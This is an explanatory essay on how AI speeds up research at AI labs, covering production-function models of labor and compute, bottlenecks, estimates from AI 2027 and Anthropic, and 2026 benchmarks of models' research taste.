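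Labor acceleration, like the progress multiplier, leaves out AI work that employees never did, such as generating training data on a huge scale. When a commenter on the earlier definition raised this, Greenblatt conceded that counting only work that employees might do or would typically do made the definition less precise. The commenter then imagined an AI that is mediocre at ordinary research tasks but extremely good at mass-producing practice environments for training other models. Such an AI could set off very rapid progress while its labor acceleration stayed below 2x, though the commenter thought this unlikely in the short term. One suggestion in the same discussion was to add an alternative test, which a company could meet if overall AI progress had become more than 1.5 times as fast.

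## From faster researchers to faster progress

Suppose AI let everyone at a lab work four times as fast. The lab's methods would not improve four times as fast, because it would still have the same number of chips. The same amount of work would have a quarter as much compute for experiments, and finished experiment code would wait for chips to become free. A lab's labor uplift is therefore larger than its progress multiplier, by an amount that depends on how well extra work can make up for scarce compute.

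Economists describe relationships like this with a production function, an equation that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Here the output is the rate of algorithmic progress, and the inputs are research labor and experiment compute.

### Greenblatt's rule

In the Redwood Research post about Mythos Preview, Greenblatt proposes this one:

algorithmic progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

L is the speed of the staff and E is experiment compute, both set to 1 for the lab without AI. An equation that raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results is a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponents work like percentages: 1% more labor yields about 0.55% more progress, and 1% more compute about 0.45%. They add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that a lab with X times the labor and X times the experiment compute would progress X times as fast. (Doubling the chips lets a lab run twice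 as many experiments, but a given experiment may not finish any sooner. Greenblatt ignores this and doubts that it matters much.)

With compute fixed, E stays at 1 and the progress multiplier is L^0.55. Greenblatt applies this to the 4x uplift from Anthropic's staff survey, treating it as serial labor acceleration for the sake of argument. Algorithmic progress would then be 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of overall progress to algorithms and the rest to bigger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress would be 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

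Doubling overall progress takes a multiplier of 2.5, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. To reach that multiplier, the staff would have to work about 5.3x as fast (2.5^(1/0.55)). Greenblatt guesses that Mythos Preview makes them 1.55x as fast, which gives a multiplier of only 1.27x and overall progress of 1.18x.

The exponents are judgments, and Greenblatt considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too:

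| Labor exponent | Progress multiplier at 4x labor | Overall progress at 4x labor | Labor acceleration needed for 2x overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.1x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

So the same 4x could fall well short of doubling AI progress or more than double it. The last column varies even more, so inferring labor uplift from observed progress is risky.

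*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how a lab's spending gives a clue to the right exponent. If compute bought more progress per dollar than researchers did, a sensible lab would shift money to compute until the advantage disappeared. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, each input's share of spending would then equal its exponent. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. A labor exponent of a third would turn 4x labor into a 1.6x multiplier and 1.4x overall progress. However, the estimate is a share of training costs rather than research spending, and labs may misjudge how much each input contributes when they decide what to spend.

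Kokotajlo and Lifland instead informally polled six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier labs, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work, so they would make progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 22%). That matches a labor exponent of about 0.57, very close to Greenblatt's, but the agreement may well be luck because the estimate relies on six respondents and an adjustment by hand.

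### How much uplift would double progress

Greenblatt's 5.3x is the lowest of three published estimates of the required uplift. Greenblatt reads the current model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, as implying about 8x. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift the company was observing, which would be about 40x if the survey's 4x is the right starting point.

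Different assumptions about training compute could explain most of the gap between 5.3x and 8x. If progress comes equally from algorithms and training compute, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, doubling overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be 3x as fast, which takes 7.4x labor under Greenblatt's exponent. Greenblatt describes the rule as a simplified version of the AI Futures model with somewhat different constants, so a gap of this size isn't surprising.

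Anthropic's figure is harder to reconcile with Greenblatt's rule, under which staff working 40 times as fast would make overall progress about 5.4 times as fast, not twice. For a 40-fold speedup to only double progress, the labor exponent would have to be about 0.25 if algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, or 0.3 if they supply half. Those values are at or just below the bottom of Greenblatt's plausible range, so Anthropic may think compute matters more than Greenblatt does. Greenblatt suspected the company had its own, less cautious model of how AI speeds up research, and asked it to publish that model or have outsiders review it.

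When Anthropic's employees reported 4x, they may also have been describing something closer to how much faster they completed tasks than how much more value they produced. The hypothetical researcher in the previous section completed her week's tasks 6 times as fast with AI but produced only 1.5 times the value. If the survey measured something closer to task speed, its result could reach 40x while serial labor acceleration was still in single digits. Greenblatt allows for this reading, under which the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

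Anthropic might also have in mind a production function in which extra labor helps less and less.

### When labor can't replace compute

A Cobb-Douglas function has no ceiling. Under Greenblatt's rule, staff working 1,000 times as fast would make algorithmic progress 45 times as fast on the same chips. People who doubt this usually prefer a constant-elasticity function, which has one more parameter:

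progress ∝ [s × L^ρ + (1 − s) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here s is the weight on labor, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing lab raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ percent. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce limits progress.

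With equal weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E). If compute stays fixed, staff who work 4 times as fast make 1.6 times the algorithmic progress, and no amount of labor can more than double it. If algorithms supply two-thirds of overall progress, AI labor could raise the total to at most 1.67 times its original rate.

A milder case appears in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay that Forethought published. With ρ = −0.2, which means σ is about 0.83, unlimited labor speeds up algorithmic progress by about 30x. The table compares these cases, with equal weights throughout:

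| Speed of staff | Multiplier, σ = 0.5 | Multiplier, σ = 0.83 | Multiplier, σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 1.9x | 2.0x |
| 10x | 1.8x | 2.8x | 3.2x |
| 40x | 1.95x | 4.5x | 6.3x |
| Unlimited | 2x | 32x | No limit |

The three columns barely differ at a 2x speed-up, so a lab that has gained only that much from AI has learned little about the upper limit on its gains.

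### Evidence on the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer σ from what labs buy. In their 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs used much more of it per employee. The size of this response implies a σ of 2.58, which would make labor and compute easy substitutes.

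However, bigger models call for bigger experiments, so a lab may need more compute just to learn as much as before. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. At 40x labor and equal weights, the multiplier is about 15x if σ is 2.58 and 1x if σ is zero.

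We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most labs, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was constant but not a third, the estimates are unaffected. If it changed over the decade, both estimates are off, and the second could be badly off, because a constant fraction implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

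Labs' continued buying of compute is evidence against a low σ for raw compute. If σ were 0.5, extra chips would stop helping once researchers became scarce, just as extra researchers would stop helping once chips became scarce. Compute has grown so much faster than staff that labs should by now have little use for more of it, yet they keep buying. This is weaker evidence against a low σ for frontier-sized experiments, because larger models have used much of the extra compute.

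Opinion inside the labs is divided. One researcher in Forethought's interviews said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so abundant labor would not speed up progress enormously. But Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a March 2024 survey in which five current and former employees of frontier companies imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast, with compute growing as usual. Their estimates of the overall pace of progress ranged from about 1.5x to 20x, with a geometric mean of about 5x. This mean is well above the 1.67x ceiling for σ = 0.5, though five people's guesses about an extreme scenario are weak evidence.

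Forethought later estimated that fully automating AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. This estimate isn't independent evidence against a ceiling, because it rests partly on researcher surveys and partly on a Cobb-Douglas model, which has no ceiling. Even so, its lower end equals the largest speedup that unlimited labor can produce when σ is 0.5.

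Cunningham and Whitfill discussed the economics paper in a July 2026 note for METR. They were most uncertain about how more capable models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. They listed several things that could make an acceleration fade, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

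Labs could learn more by running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute and comparing their progress. They also suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labor instead of human labor. A lab could spend even less by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

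### Amdahl's law

A simpler argument for a ceiling uses Amdahl's law instead of elasticities. Under this rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s) times as fast. The argument is that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, AI research can never go more than 10 times as fast.

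Suppose a team spends 20 days on each experiment: 2 days choosing it and interpreting the result, 8 days coding, and 10 days waiting for it to run. If AI codes instantly, an experiment takes 12 days and the team is 1.67 times as fast. If AI does all of the people's work instantly, an experiment takes 10 days and the team is twice as fast. In the second case, Amdahl's formula is identical to the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights and σ = 0.5, so the two ceilings come from the same argument.

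Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the time each step takes does not limit how much a lab learns. They imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Even if that work takes half of researchers' time, the AI could more than double progress by choosing much better experiments. In the example, if AI advice raised the share of experiments that lead to an improvement worth keeping from one in ten to one in five, the team would make twice as much progress, although each experiment would still take 20 days. If coding also became instant, the team would make 3.3 times as much progress.

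The reply's logic holds, but the speedup is still limited. The team's success rate can't rise above 100%, so better choices can make it at most 10 times faster, unless the improvements it finds also get bigger. The reply also depends on AI having better research taste than the people it advises, and research taste is a different skill from coding quickly.

The objection may even overstate how much an AI that only codes would help. Other teams already use the chips while one team codes, so faster coding may not let the lab run more experiments of the same size. In that case, faster coding helps only if the lab gets more out of each experiment, for instance by catching bugs before a run starts, stopping hopeless runs early, or testing an idea at a smaller scale.

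Kokotajlo and Lifland think these gains could be large. They assume a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast, then list ways to use compute better and estimate a progress multiplier of roughly 5. They acknowledge a weakness in this method. When they extended it to an AI that does the whole research job, it gave 417x, which they found implausible and replaced with 25x. Gains on such lists tend to overlap, so multiplying them counts the overlap more than once.

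### Ideas get harder to find

The estimates so far are for a single moment, but over months, faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. How much more research input a lab then needs depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this return by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. They use growth of about threefold a year for both, which gives a return of 1, meaning that doubling efficiency eventually takes a doubling of research input. An earlier Forethought report concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put the return above 1.

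Cunningham and colleagues use that figure to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Raising a model's score by one point requires methods that are about 15% more efficient. With a return of 1, research input therefore also has to rise by about 15% for each point to keep the score rising at the same rate. If a one-point improvement raises research productivity by more than that, progress accelerates by itself.

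Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point raised uplift by 9%, if uplift grew from nothing to 4x over that time. They consider even this too high, because 4x is probably an overestimate and labor is only part of research. Greenblatt's rule would turn 4x labor into 2.1x research input and lower the figure to about 5%.

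The threshold is just as uncertain. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, which would more than double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to bring a larger gain than the one before, so an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the gain from the latest one.

### From a doubling back to labor uplift

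In November 2026, Cotra ran the calculation in reverse, starting from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. If AI caused the doubling by improving methods, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than 2x, perhaps by 2.5x (if algorithms supply two-thirds of overall progress) to 3x (if they supply half). Cotra widens the range to 2x to 3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

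The next step assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labor and experiment compute matter equally, each with an exponent of 0.5. Labor uplift then has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so a 2x to 3x speed-up requires 4x to 9x uplift. That would have been enough when the faster pace began. Cotra thinks that after several months of using up easy ideas faster, the necessary uplift may be around 10x, and stresses that it could be substantially more or less. The 10x figure is for serial labor acceleration.

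Cotra doesn't show the arithmetic behind the increase to 10x, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that before AI had any real effect, research input tripled every year, just enough to keep algorithmic progress steady. AI then doubles the pace. The lab now uses up ideas twice as fast, so its research input has to grow 9-fold a year. Hiring and new chips still provide only threefold growth, so AI has to supply the rest. After six months, AI's effect on research input must have risen from 2x to about 3.5x, and labor uplift from 4x to about 12x. The progress multiplier is then about 3.5, even though algorithmic progress is only twice as fast as it was before AI.

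Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the necessary uplift. If AI had made algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, the necessary uplift after six months would be about 32x instead of 12x. If the pace had only doubled, it would be about 6x with a labor exponent of 0.7 and about 63x with an exponent of 0.3. Cotra's 10x is a reasonable central guess under equal exponents, but it isn't a measurement of how fast Anthropic's researchers work.

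Cotra notes that 10x fits informal reports of about 12x from Anthropic's staff. If the staff meant serial labor acceleration, their reports would support an exponent near 0.5. But the doubling alone isn't enough to estimate both the uplift and the exponent, so one of them must be estimated from other evidence.

If AI caused all of the doubling, some production functions would be wrong, including the one with equal weights and σ = 0.5, which limits overall progress to 1.67x. If AI caused only half of the increase, its effect on overall progress would be 1.5x. The same function allows that at 7x labor, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

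According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. That favors the less restrictive functions, and it surprised some forecasters, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether compute has started to hold back Anthropic's researchers.

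## Faster engineering and better choice of research direction

The formulas in the previous section have a single term for labor, so they can't represent the difference between an AI that codes experiments quickly and one that picks experiments worth running. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this difference is large. In *AI 2027*, AI that does all the coding gives OpenBrain a progress multiplier of 5, and AI that also chooses the experiments raises it to 25.

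Implementation covers coding, running and monitoring experiments, while selection covers choosing them and interpreting the results. Research taste is the skill behind selection. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) defines it broadly to include the intuitions and judgment behind all of a researcher's decisions. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it more narrowly as roughly how fast someone learns from experiments, so a researcher with ten times the taste needs a tenth of the resources to make the same progress.

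Faster engineering and better choice of research direction overlap. In Forethought's interviews with lab researchers, a "bug" could include misunderstanding a question, running an experiment on it, and realizing from the results that the question was misguided. An AI that prevents this helps choose the research direction, even if it does so while writing the code.

### Why coding should come first

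Code is easier to check than research decisions, and there are many human-written examples of it to train on. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to take over coding first for these two reasons, and noted that the AI of early 2025 already helped more with coding than with choosing experiments. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 also thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

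Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest two ways a lab might train research taste. It could ask a model to predict an experiment's result before the experiment runs, or ask a model whose training data ends six months ago to name the most promising breakthroughs since then. They worry that correct answers would be hard to get. Some coding tasks have the same problem, because no automatic test can confirm that a program faithfully captures what a scientist had in mind. A method that solves this for coding might also work for research.

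They are therefore not very confident about the order. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be about as good as the best human researchers at the whole job. Their median guess is that its taste will be around the 25th percentile of the company's researchers.

Some research judgments can now be checked against known results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of research ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards and trained small models to predict which idea in each pair would score higher. This covers only a narrow part of research taste, because somebody has already chosen the benchmark and narrowed the options to two.

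### From 100x coding to 5x progress

By definition, a lab with a superhuman coder can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best human coder. Combining speed, numbers and skill gives Kokotajlo and Lifland their figure of about 100x for coding. They estimate the much smaller effect on progress from five factors:

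| Factor | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5x to 3x | 2.12x |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2x to 2x | 1.55x |
| Less waste | 1.2x to 2x | 1.55x |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1x to 1.5x | 1.28x |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8x to 1x | 0.89x |
| All five multiplied | 1.9x to 18x | 5.8x |

The midpoints are geometric (the square root of the low end times the high end), which suits quantities that multiply. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation also gives 5.8x, with a 90% range of 3.4x to 10x. This range is narrower than 1.9x to 18x because the simulation treats the factors as independent, so they are unlikely to all be low or all be high.

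Flexible prioritization is the largest factor. Labs usually split their chips among several teams, because a single team would leave the chips idle while it wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that raising the top team's share of the chips from 20% to 100% would make that team about 1.5 times as fast today, but about 5 times as fast if coding took almost no time.

The 5x looks too high because it leaves no time for planning experiments or interpreting results. Suppose a team's experiment takes ten days: four for coding, four for running, and two for planning and interpreting. With five times the chips, and assuming the run speeds up in proportion, the experiment takes 6.8 days, so the team is about 1.5 times as fast. If AI codes instantly, the experiment takes six days with the original chips and 2.8 days with five times as many, a speedup of 2.1x. Reaching 5x would also require eliminating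 the two days of planning and interpreting, which a superhuman coder wouldn't necessarily shorten.

A lab with plenty of coding labor can also put more effort into shrinking experiments and shift towards research that needs little compute. Researchers interviewed by Forethought said that coding takes up most of the time in small experiments, so labs could run many more of them. But some methods work only on large models. One interviewee gave the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2.

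Labs can waste less on experiments by checking for bugs before each run, watching the run as it happens, and stopping it once the answer is clear. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in 2025 that even medium-sized experiments commonly ran overnight with nobody watching. The savings are probably smaller for the largest runs, because teams already remove most bugs at a smaller scale. More sophisticated experiments test more variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations. Lack of diversity is the only one of these factors that slows progress, because copies of one AI have the same blind spots.

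Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjust the total by intuition. A superhuman coder could also build better training environments and would help a little with selection, both of which point to a higher figure. But there may be bottlenecks they haven't thought of, and the same method gives an implausible answer for more capable AI. They settle on 5x and call it a guess.

Some evidence suggests that lists like this produce inflated totals. In 2024, Forethought interviewed five current and former lab staff, who estimated both an overall speed-up and the contributions of separate factors. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the overall estimates averaged about 5x, while the separate factors multiplied to about 14x. Shrinking 5.8x in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale would give about 2.9x. This crude correction suggests that 5x is somewhat high, even if every range in the table is reasonable.

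*AI 2027*'s forecasters have since revised their model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new version, which puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because they now assume smaller speed-ups along the way.

### Three routes to 25x

A superhuman AI researcher is as good as the best human at the whole research job, including selection, and is 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate its multiplier in three ways:

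| Method | Calculation | Result | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of speed-ups | Coder's multiplier × seven more factors | 417x | 130x to 1,900x |
| Chain of survey answers | 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.49 | 26x | 8x to 139x |
| Adjusted interviews | About 5 × 2 × 2.5 | 24x | 5x to 112x |

The list starts from the coder's multiplier and adds more factors of the same kind. Better prioritization, better debugging and early stopping, and smaller experiments each contribute another 1.5x to 3x, and fancier experiments contribute 1.1x to 1.5x. Lack of diversity now has a larger penalty, 0.3x to 1x. Research taste contributes two factors, 2x to 8x from more thinking and 1.5x to 5x from better thinking. At the geometric midpoints of their ranges, the two taste factors multiply to 11x and the other five to 6.7x.

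Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the resulting 417x, but the 5x comes from the same method, so rejecting one casts doubt on the other. If the correct figure for the superhuman researcher is 25x instead of 417x, reducing the superhuman coder's 5.8x by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale gives about 2.6x.

#### The chain of survey answers

Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a lab whose staff all work 30 times as fast on the same chips, which they estimate would make progress 7 times as fast (see the previous section). They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, a figure they base on brainstorming what the extra people could do, and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher. For the loss of diversity, they make what they call a wild guess, with a midpoint of about 0.49x.

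The 7x estimate draws on informal polls about compute. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median respondent expected ten times the compute to make their research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, and the median is probably towards the high end of that range. About a quarter expected their research to be less than 1.2 times as fast, and 37% expected it to be more than twice as fast. A Slack poll of six AI safety researchers gave a median of only 1.18x.

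For comparison, Greenblatt's rule implies that ten times the experiment compute would make algorithmic progress 2.8 times as fast. The poll respondents may do work that needs less compute than frontier research, and they may lack the staff to use ten times as many chips.

The 7x depends on the Slack poll's other question, which asked how fast people would work with a tenth of their compute. Answers ranged from 20% of current speed to no change. One person gave separate answers for theoretical and empirical work, which Kokotajlo and Lifland counted as two data points. Without their adjustment of the median from 60% to 40%, the first step would be 14x instead of 7x, and the whole chain would give about 50x. The individual answers imply anything from about 3x to 30x for the first step alone. (There is also a small arithmetic slip. Extrapolating from 40% at a tenth of the compute gives 26% at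 a thirtieth, not 22%, which would raise the final figure from 26x to about 28x.)

The factor for better researchers comes from a survey of eight friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person, compared with everyone being as good as its median person. The median answer was 6.25x, higher than the 4x that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed beforehand. Because real companies already have some excellent people, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that replacing the current staff with the best would capture half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which gives the square root of 6.25, or 2.5x.

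When the same people considered research taste alone, the median was 3.25x. If taste and engineering skill multiply, that leaves about 1.9x for engineering. This is *AI 2027*'s most direct evidence that choosing research directions matters more than implementation. Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to the very high pay of top researchers, which suggests that the companies see large differences between researchers too.

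However, nobody has seen a lab staffed entirely by its best researchers, so respondents had to extrapolate from colleagues whose success may be partly due to luck, or to having more chips and stronger teams. Either would exaggerate the effect of taste. These eight answers matter a great deal because Kokotajlo and Lifland also square the 3.25x to get from the superhuman researcher's 25x to 250x for the next milestone.

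#### The adjusted interviews

The March 2024 survey question about 30 fast AI copies of each employee, described in the previous section, comes from Forethought's interviews. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the average answer of about 5x. They double it because the question covered overall progress, then multiply by 2.5 because the copies were only as good as the people they replaced.

The five researchers disagreed widely, and some of their answers depended on how much progress they were asked to consider:

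| Researcher | Three years of progress | Ten years of progress | Other amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x as fast | 2x to 2.5x | 30 years: 3x |
| 2 | | | Five years: 3.3x |
| 3 | | | 60 years: 20x |
| 4 | 10x | 2.5x to 3.3x | |
| 5 | 3x | 5x to 10x | |

The fourth researcher expected the speed-up to fade over a longer period, and the fifth expected it to grow. They disagreed even more about its causes. One thought allocating people and chips better would speed up a project by 10x to 100x, and another put the gain at 5%.

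With only five interviewees, one answer can change the result a lot. Without the researcher who said 20x, the average would fall from about 5x to 3.5x, and the final estimate from 24x to about 18x. Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Coding agents were at an early stage at the time, so the interviewees had little experience of delegating research to AI.

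Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the survey chain and the interviews gave such similar results, which is partly why they settled on 25x. The agreement is weaker than it looks, in part because both calculations include the same 2.5x from the same eight friends. Without it, and before any allowance for lost diversity, the chain implies 21x for 30 fast copies of each employee, while the interviews imply 10x. The wild guess about diversity then roughly halves the chain's total, but the interview calculation leaves it out. The chain and the interviews would give 26x and 12x if both included that guess, or 52x and 24x if neither did.

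The wide ranges are therefore more informative than the midpoints. The interview range starts at 5x, the same as the forecast for a superhuman coder. The surveys make it plausible that better selection adds a lot, but we can't tell from them whether it multiplies the pace of progress by two, five or ten.

### When coding is no longer scarce

Once coding is fast, choosing what to code could limit progress. Suppose a lab's chips can run 100 experiments a month, its engineers can code 100, and one idea in ten works. The lab then gets 10 successes a month. If AI lets it code 1,000 experiments a month, it can still run only 100 of them. Picking those at random would still give 10 successes, but with perfect judgment the lab would run the 100 that work. Faster coding makes judgment more valuable in this example because the lab has more ideas to choose from.

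Something like this seems to be happening at Anthropic. In June 2026 the company reported that its staff were producing far more ideas, tools and initiatives than it could pursue. One employee said that people come up with the ideas, and models implement and test them about ten times as fast as before. The company thinks people are still better than models at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

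But experiments that take little compute can also replace taste. If the lab's chips could run all 1,000 experiments, it would find the 100 good ideas without any taste. Anthropic argues that most AI progress works more like this. Ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and in between researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The company therefore expects progress to keep accelerating even if Claude never develops good taste.

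Its best example is an April 2026 project that tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Teams of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The agents could make up for weaker judgment by making many attempts, because each attempt was cheap and had a clear score.

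Repeated attempts may also find the same easy improvements. Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR compare a research agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. In a passage quoted in *Does AI speed up research?*, they say that in March 2026 agents could improve frontier algorithms by about as much as a week of skilled human work, but running an agent twice did not give two weeks' worth. The paper concludes that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas, but the apple-picking model implies only that some ideas are beyond an agent's reach at a given time.

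How much judgment matters probably depends on how much compute a fair test takes. A lab can try hundreds of ways to filter training data on a small model and keep whatever works. It can't do that with an idea that helps only in a very large run, so someone has to judge whether to try it. There may also be a limit to how good anyone's choices can get. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that noisy results impose such a limit and that many people already choose well. Another suspected that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, which would leave much room for improvement. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who are at the optimistic end, guess that an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better at selection than the best people.

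### Tests of research judgment in 2026

In 2025, estimates of AI's research taste were mostly guesswork. Researchers have since tested it in several ways, and models do best when someone else has already chosen the problem.

Judging proposals is hard even for experts. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which someone had a strong preference after discussion, and estimated human agreement on these is 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most models were close to chance. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may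 be wrong about which research would succeed.

Models can also rate research ideas too favorably. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can spot unsound methods in 1,099 machine learning proposals, using conference reviewers' scores as the standard. According to a summary in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), the models were strongly biased toward approval. A lab that relied on such a model to filter ideas would still spend compute on many bad ones.

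Models seem to be better at identifying popular topics than at planning specific research on them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the papers that human researchers later wrote. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature those papers cited, and 18% at matching their ideas. They could identify the tasks and methods a field was working on, but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Matching other people's papers is a questionable measure of taste, since the best idea may be one that nobody else has had. However, experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper.

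Kanke looked at how well models choose among their own ideas. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five, and ranked the experiments in each set by how worthwhile they seemed. A separate AI attempted all 415 experiments, and other models judged the results. They rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, though only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

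The models' rankings added little. Their first choice was the judges' favorite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment they had written down first did about as well. They tended to write down obvious ideas first and then rank them in roughly the same order. The judges were all models too, so there is no human score, and the models ranking the experiments knew that every experiment would run regardless.

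Anthropic tested smaller decisions using its researchers' real sessions with Claude. It found 129 moments when a researcher was about to take an unproductive detour, then had several models propose a next step at each one. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for the later Mythos Preview. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

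The improvement between models is informative, but 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgment than the researchers. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, the researchers would have to be about to go wrong in more than two-thirds of cases for the model to make better decisions than they did overall.

The strongest results come from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well models design and interpret experiments on a fixed problem. The models and human experts only described experiments and read the reports. The same AI agent wrote the code for all of them, so that the results would not depend on their coding ability. Participants had 40 hours on one high-end chip for each of eight tasks, such as selecting training data. The baseline was the best human attempt on each task, from a group of 24 experts who designed their experiments without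 AI help.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the experts to reach the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn express this as a compute multiplier of 2.3x, with a 95% range of 1.15x to 4.37x. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the models have recently improved more at reaching a given result sooner than at reaching better results.

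These tasks had quick, reliable scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts Claude was compared with had still seen their scores. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling real improvements from noise, and they rarely repeated experiments to check.

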